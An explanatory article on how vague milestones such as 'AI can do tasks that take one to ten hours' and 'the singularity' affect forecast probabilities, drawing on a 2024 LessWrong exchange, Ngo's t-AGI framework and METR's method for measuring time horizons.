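# What "AI can do tasks that take a human one to ten hours" and "the singularity" mean, and how definitions change forecast probabilities

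## The 2029 forecast and the dispute over its wording

AI forecasters put probabilities or dates on future developments in artificial intelligence, which they usually describe as milestones. One common milestone is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Another is "the singularity", a proposed period of extreme, self-reinforcing technological change. Neither has a single accepted meaning, so two people can read the same forecast and disagree about what would make it come true.

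A short exchange from 2024 is a good example. In March, the forecaster and blogger Nathan Young (2024) published *The World in 2029*, which describes an ordinary morning five years ahead. He posted it on his blog and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about the risks of AI write. The piece reads like a story, but most of its claims come with a percentage. These were his own forecasts, "done rapidly", and he added links to prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

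In the 2029 forecast, the claim "And yet we haven't hit the singularity yet" has a probability of 90%. In the next sentence, the claim "AIs are only capable of doing tasks that took 1-10 hours in 2024" has a probability of 60%.

Young also gave an 80% chance that the sense of speed people had felt since 2023 would not have let up, a 70% chance that OpenAI would have made significant progress towards automating AI engineers, and a 60% chance that some simple job roles would have been fully automated. So he expected five years of fast progress without reaching a singularity, a combination that readers later questioned.

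The word "only" also matters in the claim about tasks, because it sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. The other 40% therefore has to cover two opposite outcomes, one in which AI in 2029 still cannot do tasks that take a person an hour and one in which it can complete projects that take people weeks.

### The replies

One commenter on LessWrong found the two claims hard to reconcile. They argued that AI companies would do research several times faster with AI that could handle ten-hour tasks, and that a singularity would then be at least 15% likely to follow within months or years. They also pointed out that companies have better models in-house than they have released. If the public can use AI that handles tasks of one to ten hours, the companies might already have AI that handles tasks of ten to a hundred hours.

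The commenter did not explain the 15% figure, but Young's numbers give a similar one. If a singularity requires AI well past the ten-hour mark, then the 60% (AI that tops out at one to ten hours) and the 10% (a singularity) are separate outcomes. Together they give a 70% chance that AI gets at least as far as tasks of one to ten hours, and the singularity accounts for 10 of those 70 points, or about 14%. Any additional chance of AI that goes past ten hours without causing a singularity would lower that share.

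The forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, replied next. He agreed that anything under 15% seemed too low on most reasonable definitions, but he had more sympathy for Young's position than the first commenter did, depending on what Young had meant. He wrote that both phrases were "underdefined" and that clearer versions could lead to significantly different probabilities.

He showed this with two readings of the phrase about tasks. On the stronger reading, AI can do *every* cognitive task that takes a person one to ten hours, and do it as well as the best human expert. He thought it pretty clear that progress would then be extremely fast, partly because such an AI could already do the vast majority of much longer tasks. The weaker reading borrows a standard from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, under which AI beats *most* experts on *most* cognitive tasks when the experts get one to ten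 hours. In that case, elifland thought fast progress was much less clear, because the work would still have to wait for people at various points.

These readings differ by only a few words. He edited his own comment to add "the best" before "human expert", which raises the standard from a competent professional to the top of the field. He also noted that the tasks people care about change with their length, so "one to ten hours" refers to a different kind of work from "one to ten minutes", not just longer work.

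He saw little agreement on how to define the singularity. He mentioned one formal attempt, from a report by the researcher Tom Davidson, based on how quickly the effective computing power behind AI doubles, but found it unclear what that would correspond to in the real world. Then he asked the other two what they had been imagining.

### What the participants had in mind

The post's author replied that he had been trying to use Ngo's terms, but added that AI would probably be worse at work for which there is little training data. It might be able to set up a website that sells shoes, which he counted as a job of one to ten hours, and still be poor at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. One such weakness would make the claim false under the "every task" reading, but not under Ngo's standard, which allows an AI to fail at some tasks as long as it beats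 most experts on most of them.

He defined the singularity more loosely, as the point when things are "undeniably zooming, or perhaps even have zoomed", with new AI technology coming out daily, or perhaps a "godlike AGI". He asked whether anyone had a better definition.

The commenter who started the discussion gave different answers. By AI capable of one-to-ten-hour tasks, they meant AI roughly as good as a software engineer who earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A further reply said this sounded about right, then narrowed it to a junior developer who needs to be given individual features to build. The commenter admitted that their idea of the singularity was "pretty hazy". They pictured AI that is better than 99% of human experts at 99% of tasks, and thought that by then the question about AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, would have resolved "yes", and possibly its question about superintelligence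 too.

These answers could come true years apart, even though they sound compatible. An engineer on $150,000 a year does a lot of work that doesn't divide neatly into ten-hour tasks, such as keeping a large codebase in mind for months, deciding what is worth building, and settling disagreements with colleagues. The junior developer fits the original phrase better because someone else has already divided the work into tasks. Both answers are also about software, whereas Young's sentence isn't limited to it.

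One idea of a singularity, "zooming", is about the speed of change, and the other, "99% of experts at 99% of tasks", is about a level of ability, so either could happen without the other. The commenter thought it plausible that AI roughly as good as people at most things could bring enormous economic growth. That would surely count as zooming, even though the AI would fall well short of the 99% standard. They expected the main obstacle to that growth to be companies or governments holding the technology back. The same obstacle could also produce the reverse case, in which AI beats nearly every expert but daily life goes on much as before. Anyone who shares the commenter's view of growth should give "no singularity by 2029" a higher probability if the test is the 99% standard than if it is economic growth of that kind.

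One participant forecast a reworded version of the task claim, giving a 50% chance that within four years AI would be able to do ten hours of research at the level of a software engineer paid $100,000. This isn't directly comparable to Young's 60%, because it specifies research, sets a skill level, ends about a year earlier, and drops the "only", so an AI that could do a month of research would also count.

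### The vocabulary of forecasting

The wording matters more now than in 2024, because AI has passed ten hours by one measure but not by others. The research organisation METR calculates a time horizon mostly from software tasks, and that figure passed ten hours in February 2026. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but no test for it is universally accepted. Writers who need a more precise definition tend to supply their own. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, for instance, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs created in the future. An AI could meet many looser definitions long before it met this one. Superintelligence is AI that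 far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work.

A **forecasting question** asks whether something will happen by a certain date, or when it will happen, in a form that events can eventually answer. A typical example is Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), which concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The question names the test and the score, so forecasters don't have to decide whether the puzzles measure real intelligence. It opened in October 2024 and closes on 1 January 2030, and at one point the combined estimate of its 19 forecasters was 18 June 2026.

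Turning an idea like "AI that reasons well" into a question like that one is called **operationalisation**. It means replacing a vague phrase with a test that observers could agree has been passed or failed. Some meaning is always lost, since a score on a set of puzzles is narrower than reasoning. In a separate discussion about AI policy, elifland called operationalising disagreements well "hard and time-consuming", then offered a few rough attempts. One was that in January 2028 fewer than 10% of Americans would consider AI the most important problem, which an opinion poll could settle. Another was that US regulation of AI would be "generally less stringent" than when the previous president left office. That is much harder to judge, because a government can loosen some rules while it tightens others.

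**Resolution criteria** are the written conditions that decide how a question is settled, including details the headline leaves out, such as who judges, which sources count and what happens in borderline cases. A malaria forecast in Young's post illustrates why they matter. He wrote that malaria had perhaps been eradicated in sub-Saharan Africa by 2029, and gave this 50%. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who works in global health pointed out that the underlying prediction was about eradication in a single country, so the same 50% was now attached to a far more ambitious claim. The same reader raised a similar doubt about the forecast that cultivated meat would be common on London menus, since it could become a novelty at many high-end restaurants and still have little effect on the meat market.

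Forecasters express timing in two main ways. A **probability by a date** is the chance that an event will have happened by a chosen date. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. A **median date** is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

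A median date and a probability by a given date are easy to convert into each other at a single point. Kokotajlo's median means a 50% chance by mid 2028, and a chance below 30% by the end of 2028 means a median after that year. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because they are about different events. A company could find its AI coders indispensable well before it had automated the rest of its research.

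The median also differs from the **mode**, the single most likely year. The scenario *AI 2027* takes its name from a mode, and in November 2025 it added a note saying so, after readers had taken the title for a firm prediction of when AGI would arrive. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of the following two years, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total probability first passes 50%.

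People who object to a forecast can also be unclear about which of these numbers they mean. elifland lists several things people mean when they call someone "overconfident". He believes the word originally described giving a probability too far from 50%. But people also use it for a forecast they merely think is wrong. For example, someone might call a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 overconfident and suggest 10% instead, even though 10% is the more confident forecast in the original sense.

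Finally, an **unconditional probability** is the chance of an event, taking everything into account, while a **conditional probability** is the chance of the event assuming that something else is true. The 75% that elifland gave the forecast about American opinion was conditional on no transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arriving first. Suppose someone accepts that 75%, thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI before 2028, and is certain that its arrival would make at least 10% of Americans name AI as the top problem. Their unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

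Young did not say whether his percentages were conditional or unconditional. Because the sentence about one-to-ten-hour tasks directly follows the one about the singularity not having happened, a reader could reasonably take the 60% as conditional on no singularity. If a singularity would take AI beyond ten-hour tasks, the unconditional chance on that reading is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the 60% was already unconditional, then under the same assumption the chance given no singularity is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%.

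## What "can do tasks that take one to ten hours" leaves open

Anyone who tried in 2029 to check Young's sentence about tasks would first have to make about eight decisions that he left open, several of which could change the answer on their own.

### The missing details

The most basic decision is how many tasks the AI has to be able to do. In everyday speech, this depends on context. Someone who can cook Thai food may know only four dishes, but we expect a surgeon who can take out an appendix to succeed in nearly every case. "AI can do tasks that take a person five hours" could refer to a few such tasks, half of them, most of them or all of them.

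It also matters whether the tasks come from software, from everything people do at a computer, or from all work that mainly takes thought. Two benchmarks from October 2025 gave very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average, and experts rated 47.6% of the best model's work as at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 complete freelance projects with a median human time of 11.5 hours, and the best AI agent did 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. AI could do about half of the work that fills a professional's day going by the first result, but almost none going by the second.

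Part of the reason is that the GDPval team wrote the full context of each task into the prompt, and found that models did worse with less of it. The freelance projects also include a lot of animation, architecture and product design. The best score on these projects has since risen to 15.8%, with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would leave much uncertain about what AI can do. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that such a score would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions.

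The length of a task depends on who does it. Suppose an engineer who wrote a program can fix a bug in it in 40 minutes, while a new hire needs five hours because she has to work out how the program fits together. If an AI fixes the bug, the task is below Young's range by the engineer's time but in the middle of it by the new hire's. METR measures task length using people close to the new hire. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but little or no prior knowledge of the project. Top engineers would be faster, as METR notes elsewhere, so the same tasks would count as shorter if their times were used.

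Most emails take less than an hour to write, as Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out, yet billions of people still write them. A good reply often depends on what the writer already knows about the recipient, and the writing time doesn't include how long it took to learn that.

An AI can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR's best-known figure uses a 50% success rate, which could mean that the AI always succeeds on half of the tasks or that it succeeds on half of its attempts at each task. METR says the reality is somewhere in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

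METR thinks a 50% success rate may be enough for code that a person can check in a minute, but that some work needs 98% or more before it's worth handing over. Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% time horizon of something more like hours or days. That AI would be far beyond Young's range of one to ten hours at 50% reliability but might still be within it at 90%.

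His sentence doesn't limit how long the AI can take, so one that needs a month for a five-hour job could qualify, although METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. He doesn't limit what the AI can cost either. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each freelance project, when the median price for a professional was $200.

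Young also doesn't say whether unreleased AI would count. METR's public figures cover only released models and can appear well after release, so a forecaster who relied on them could date the ability months too late.

The words "in 2024" could fix how long people took, the list of tasks, or both. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI output per unit of energy, uses two human times for the same GDPval tasks, one for an expert working alone and one for an expert using AI. If a market report takes twelve hours alone and four with AI, only the second time is in Young's range. Some people already worked with AI in 2024 and others didn't, so the year doesn't settle which time to use. Fixing the list at 2024 would also leave out any kind of work people took up later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists what makes a task "the same" across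 models of different eras as a question researchers still dispute.

Because of the word "only", Young's claim requires AI to have reached one hour by 2029 but stopped short of ten. If a single success is enough, AI passes both limits early, because it gets past ten hours as soon as it completes one project that takes a person a week. If AI has to be able to do every task, both limits are hard to reach. A looser definition of "can do" therefore makes it more likely that AI will have reached one hour and less likely that it will have stopped short of ten, so the probability of the claim could move either way.

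### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo's terms, which Young had been trying to use, settle some of these questions. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) treats AGI as a matter of degree. He defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, traces the idea of measuring AI in human time to Ngo and credits METR with making it measurable.

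Ngo gave examples for six values of t.

| t | Tasks on which the AI would have to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia, basic intuitions about physics, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, blurring an image in Photoshop, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, most white-collar tasks (diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion), therapy, learning the rules of a new game |
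| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, developing an app, running experiments, reviewing papers, summarising books |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, becoming proficient in a new field, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

He stopped at a year because people can almost always break longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't need the full context. He didn't say whether a day means eight working hours, which would put everything in the fourth row inside Young's range, or twenty-four, which would put it outside.

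Ngo expected time to matter mainly because staying coherent over a long task is very difficult, even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the material it was trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and real time, so developers can gather less data.

He compared AI with experts because most people have barely tried most tasks, so "better than most humans at chess" is a poor standard. He set aside how much computing power the AI uses because he expected that an AI able to do a task at all would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's supply.

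Ngo added a second number to describe AI beyond the level of individual experts. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity cooperating for a year. One reader asked how anyone could measure that, given that eight billion people can't work on one task together. The extension also tightens the standard even when n is 1, because a (t, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual, whereas a t-AGI only has to beat most experts.

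Readers have taken both uses of "most" in the basic definition to mean more than 50%. If there are 100 tasks with 100 experts on each, the AI can be compared with a person 10,000 times. It meets Ngo's standard if it beats 51 experts on each of 51 tasks, which is 2,601 wins. To be as good as the best expert on every task, it has to win or tie all 10,000 comparisons.

The replies to Young focused on that difference. An AI with 2,601 wins may have lost every contest that involved choosing a research direction or making sense of a strange result, and a company using it would still have to wait for its staff to do those things. elifland expected different speeds of progress from the two AIs because one that never loses could do those things too.

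A claim about "every" task is also easy to disprove, because a single failure makes it false. Ngo used this stronger wording himself when he predicted that, more likely than not, by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The results in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work, suggest that this didn't happen. Among the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for AI agents, meaning five models averaged less than 30% of the available marks. Some of those tasks take longer than ten minutes, so this isn't an exact test, but one failure on a shorter task would be enough to disprove the prediction.

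### Twelve tasks, four readings

The same AI can pass or fail depending on the definition. Suppose that in 2029 someone picks twelve tasks that take a typical expert between one and ten hours, and has an AI attempt each of them many times. An attempt succeeds if the work is at least as good as the expert's.

| Task | Human time | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in an unfamiliar web app | 1 hour | 95% |
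| Add a payment page to an online shop | 3 hours | 90% |
| Write tests for a data system | 4 hours | 85% |
| Convert a program to another language | 8 hours | 80% |
| Summarise a 300-page report | 6 hours | 85% |
| Draft a tenancy agreement | 2 hours | 70% |
| Build a sales forecast | 5 hours | 65% |
| Schedule a conference from speakers' emails | 7 hours | 55% |
| Design an experiment for a new sensor | 9 hours | 30% |
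| Animate a short advertisement | 10 hours | 25% |
| Write out the parts of a jazz recording | 4 hours | 10% |
| Play a new video game and report its faults | 3 hours | 5% |

If the claim is about software and requires an average success rate of at least 50%, the AI passes, because it averages 87.5% on the first four tasks. It also passes if it has to succeed at least half the time on most of the twelve tasks, since it does so on eight. It fails if it has to succeed at least 80% of the time on most of them, since it does so on only five. It also fails if it has to succeed at least half the time on every task, because it falls short on the last four.

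The second result depends heavily on who chose the tasks. If two of the eight tasks that the AI usually gets right were replaced with two more like the jazz recording, it would pass on six of the twelve, which is not most of them. The table also can't show whether AI is "only" capable of tasks this long, because it doesn't include any longer tasks.

### Whether time is a good measure of difficulty

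The researcher Steven Byrnes objected to t-AGI in the comments on Ngo's post. He wrote that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions built up over many years. It would be odd to call answering them a one-second task. Byrnes suggested that the human in the comparison should start out knowing only what appears several times on the internet. He also preferred to measure a task by how many months it would take to train someone who had read the whole internet to do it, an idea he adapted from a book by Cal Newport.

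Ngo replied that, without training, a college graduate could do many things that the AI of 2023 couldn't, such as finishing a long video game or spending a month planning an event. He thought it unfair to ask only about the subject an expert had studied, since GPT-4 would know other things that the expert didn't.

Byrnes then proposed letting Witten pose a question that no AI could answer. Ngo replied that an AI could also pose one that no human could answer in a second. Byrnes considered this cheating, because the AI couldn't answer Witten's question however long it had. Ngo said that this was the point of his framework, which compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. The framework therefore settles the question of speed, which Young left open, in the AI's favour.

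Byrnes's other objection was that tasks of equal length can be very different. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but he thought AI could do it soon. He had once spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, would behave, and had built up a set of concepts that existed nowhere else. He thought a month of that kind of research was "forever beyond" language models without new algorithms.

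Ngo accepted that one-month tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but he expected them to do so closer together than someone without his framework would. He also disagreed about the book. He thought AI might soon write a passable summary but would take much longer to beat one that an expert had spent a month on, because the expert's summary would explore many connected ideas too.

METR deals with part of this problem by not classifying a task as long if people could easily split it into shorter ones. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a summary that a team could write chapter by chapter is a much shorter task than a month of lidar research.

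Later evidence is mixed. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 44.4% of tasks that took people under half an hour were hard for AI, compared with 76.3% of those that took over two hours. On the freelance projects, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The Center concluded that time horizons don't work for such a varied set of jobs, although it accepts them for coding. Its finding supports Byrnes more than Ngo, at least for work as varied as freelancing.

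A separate commenter objected to the top of Ngo's scale because learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year. An AI that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new one would therefore still leave work for people. Ngo's argument about splitting up long projects does little to answer this objection, because later stages of training depend on earlier ones. His table lists becoming proficient in a new field as a one-month task, but becoming a surgeon takes much more than that.

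*The "Length" of "Horizons"* makes the broadest version of the complaint. It doubts that the very different kinds of difficulty involved in, for example, discovering the laws of electromagnetism can all be measured in units of time. Even if that doubt is correct, task length could still be useful within one field.

### How quickly t might grow

In the same comments, Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast t would increase. Ngo's "very haphazard" estimate was that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, starting from one second in 2023, though he said someone could probably persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years. Kokotajlo expected slower growth at first and then a sharp acceleration. He listed both views year by year and put a question mark next to his version of Ngo's.

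| Year | Ngo's view | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds (8 minutes) | Infinity (singularity) |
| 2028 | 2,500 seconds (42 minutes) | |
| 2029 | 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | |
| 2030 | 50,000 seconds (14 hours) | |

Ngo's column puts AI in Young's range in 2029 and beyond it in 2030. Someone who accepted both Ngo's definition and his pace would therefore expect roughly what Young forecasts. In Kokotajlo's column, AI passes through the whole range within about a year, and by 2029 there is no upper limit, so "only" no longer applies.

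Kokotajlo gave two reasons for the jump. He thought AI that was really good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a bit more training to manage much longer ones, and that it would also speed up AI research. On the first point he disagreed with Ngo, who thought AI would need a lot of expensive practice on long tasks. Kokotajlo thought developers could train it mostly on short tasks and then add a little practice on long ones. He traced his differences with several other forecasters to the same question, and estimated that with 2020 methods the necessary training would take about ten million times less computation than they believed.

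Kokotajlo explained that these numbers stand for AI that can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks up to a given length. METR's figure of more than ten hours in 2026 comes mostly from software tasks and requires success only half the time, so it doesn't show that both men were too cautious.

Ngo's pace also gives a rough idea of how much later AI would meet the stronger reading of Young's phrase. He expected the first AI to qualify at 100 times a given task length to be far better than any human at tasks of the original length. If task length grows tenfold every 1.5 years, it grows a hundredfold in three. On his assumptions, AI would beat most experts at most ten-hour tasks about three years before it was far better than anyone at them.

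That calculation treats every tenfold gain as equally hard, which may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 software tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, and that difficulty rose much more steeply after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same holds outside software, AI that improved at a steady rate would seem to advance quickly up to half-hour tasks and then slow down just before it reached Young's range.

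## How METR measures task length, and how its choices change the answer

Ngo's scale did not include a test. METR built one for software work, and the debate over whether AI can do ten-hour tasks is now mostly about METR's numbers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and gave leading models of the day, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Less than a year later, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Both figures depend on many choices, and several reasonable alternatives would bring the Opus 4.6 figure below ten hours.

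### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

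METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them, usually giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours while two others give up, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average of the two successful times would be five.

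METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no usable human times for them, or too few. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. METR successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it believes take eight hours or more.

Next, the AI attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. It works inside a "scaffold", software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR searches the transcripts for signs of cheating, and reviewers check the suspicious ones. The time the AI takes does not affect the result.

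Finally, METR fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian write it like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, so an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, gives log 4. a reflects the AI's general ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. Because the formula uses log2(t), going from one hour to two lowers the log-odds as much as going from five hours to ten.

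METR picks the values of a and b that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. To get error bars, it randomly redraws the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

### Working out a horizon

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a = b × log2(t) and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.386/b).

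Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. These lengths differ by a factor of 10.3, or 3.36 doublings, so the slope b is 1.386 ÷ 3.36, or about 0.41. A separate fit to METR's public data in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) implies nearly the same slope, about 0.42.

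With t in hours, a is 1.48. For a one-hour task, log2(t) is zero, so the log-odds are 1.48 and the predicted success rate is 81%. For a ten-hour task, the log-odds are 1.48 − 1.37 = 0.11, so the predicted success rate is 53%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a steeper curve, with a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 90 minutes.

| Human time | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
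| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 85% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 75% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 40% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 19% |

By the usual 50% measure, Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but at 80% Gemini's is longer. Opus 4.6 can handle Young's whole range if success half the time is enough, but it has only just reached the bottom of that range if the requirement is four successes out of five. Across the six recent models that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is about four to ten times as long as the 80% one.

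Both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so they aren't separate measurements. METR warns that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when the AI gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

The data can't support the 99% horizon that the formula gives for Opus 4.6. At 99%, the log-odds are 4.6, which puts the horizon about 11 doublings below 12 hours, at 19 seconds.

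METR fits the curve to tasks of every length, including many on which the AI fails about half the time. The same shape may not hold at the extreme, where an AI might fail one time in a hundred for some reason that has little to do with length. METR estimates that checking this would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, but its whole suite has only 228 tasks.

The tasks used to measure a 99% horizon would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them had broken instructions or faulty scoring, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, but we can't work out their current length from that rate alone.

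### The people who set the times

METR measures task length by how long humans take, so errors in the human times carry over into the horizons. If all of METR's times were twice as long as they should be, every log2(t) would be too high by one. The fitted b would stay the same, and every horizon would be double its correct length. The rate at which horizons double would not change, so this kind of error matters far more for whether AI has reached ten hours than for how fast it is improving.

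METR averages only the successful human times for each task, which could make a task look shorter than it is for most people if only the quickest finish it. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would move Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. METR's choice of average also matters, since ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

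However, the people who were timed lacked prior knowledge of the projects, which makes the measured horizon longer. If someone who already knew a project would need a third of the time, a 12-hour horizon would be only four hours when measured by that person's time. No single conversion factor will be right for every task, because prior knowledge saves days on some tasks and no time on others.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A more ordinary group might well be slower, which would lengthen the horizons. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

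Even if the times aren't consistently biased, they are rough. In a methods note, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. For example, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

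Random errors in the task times can inflate the longest horizons, because the tasks that appear longest will include some whose times are too high by chance, and an AI that passes them gets too much credit. METR's note estimates a correction by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The author puts little weight on the exact figure and, for leading models generally, can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

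### The choice of tasks

The field of work affects the horizon much more than any of these choices. If the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use still holds for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon on software tasks would fall to 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer use. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

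These comparisons are less reliable than the software figures. For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR had to use benchmarks with less detailed data, many of them less robust than its own. In some fields, longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, as with the freelance projects, so the method may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance coding jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

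Even within software, the results depend on whether a program or a person grades the work. Code can pass automated tests and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept. METR found that AI performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. The agents it tested also did worse on "messier" tasks, and most jobs are messier than benchmark tasks.

Replacing some tasks with others of the same general kind can also change the results a lot. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated task length rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

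Because the suite has so few long tasks, a handful of them can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems, and a developer could in principle train on those tasks. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, most changed by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high RE-Bench scores. It succeeded every time on one problem, training a small chatbot, that its predecessor had always failed.

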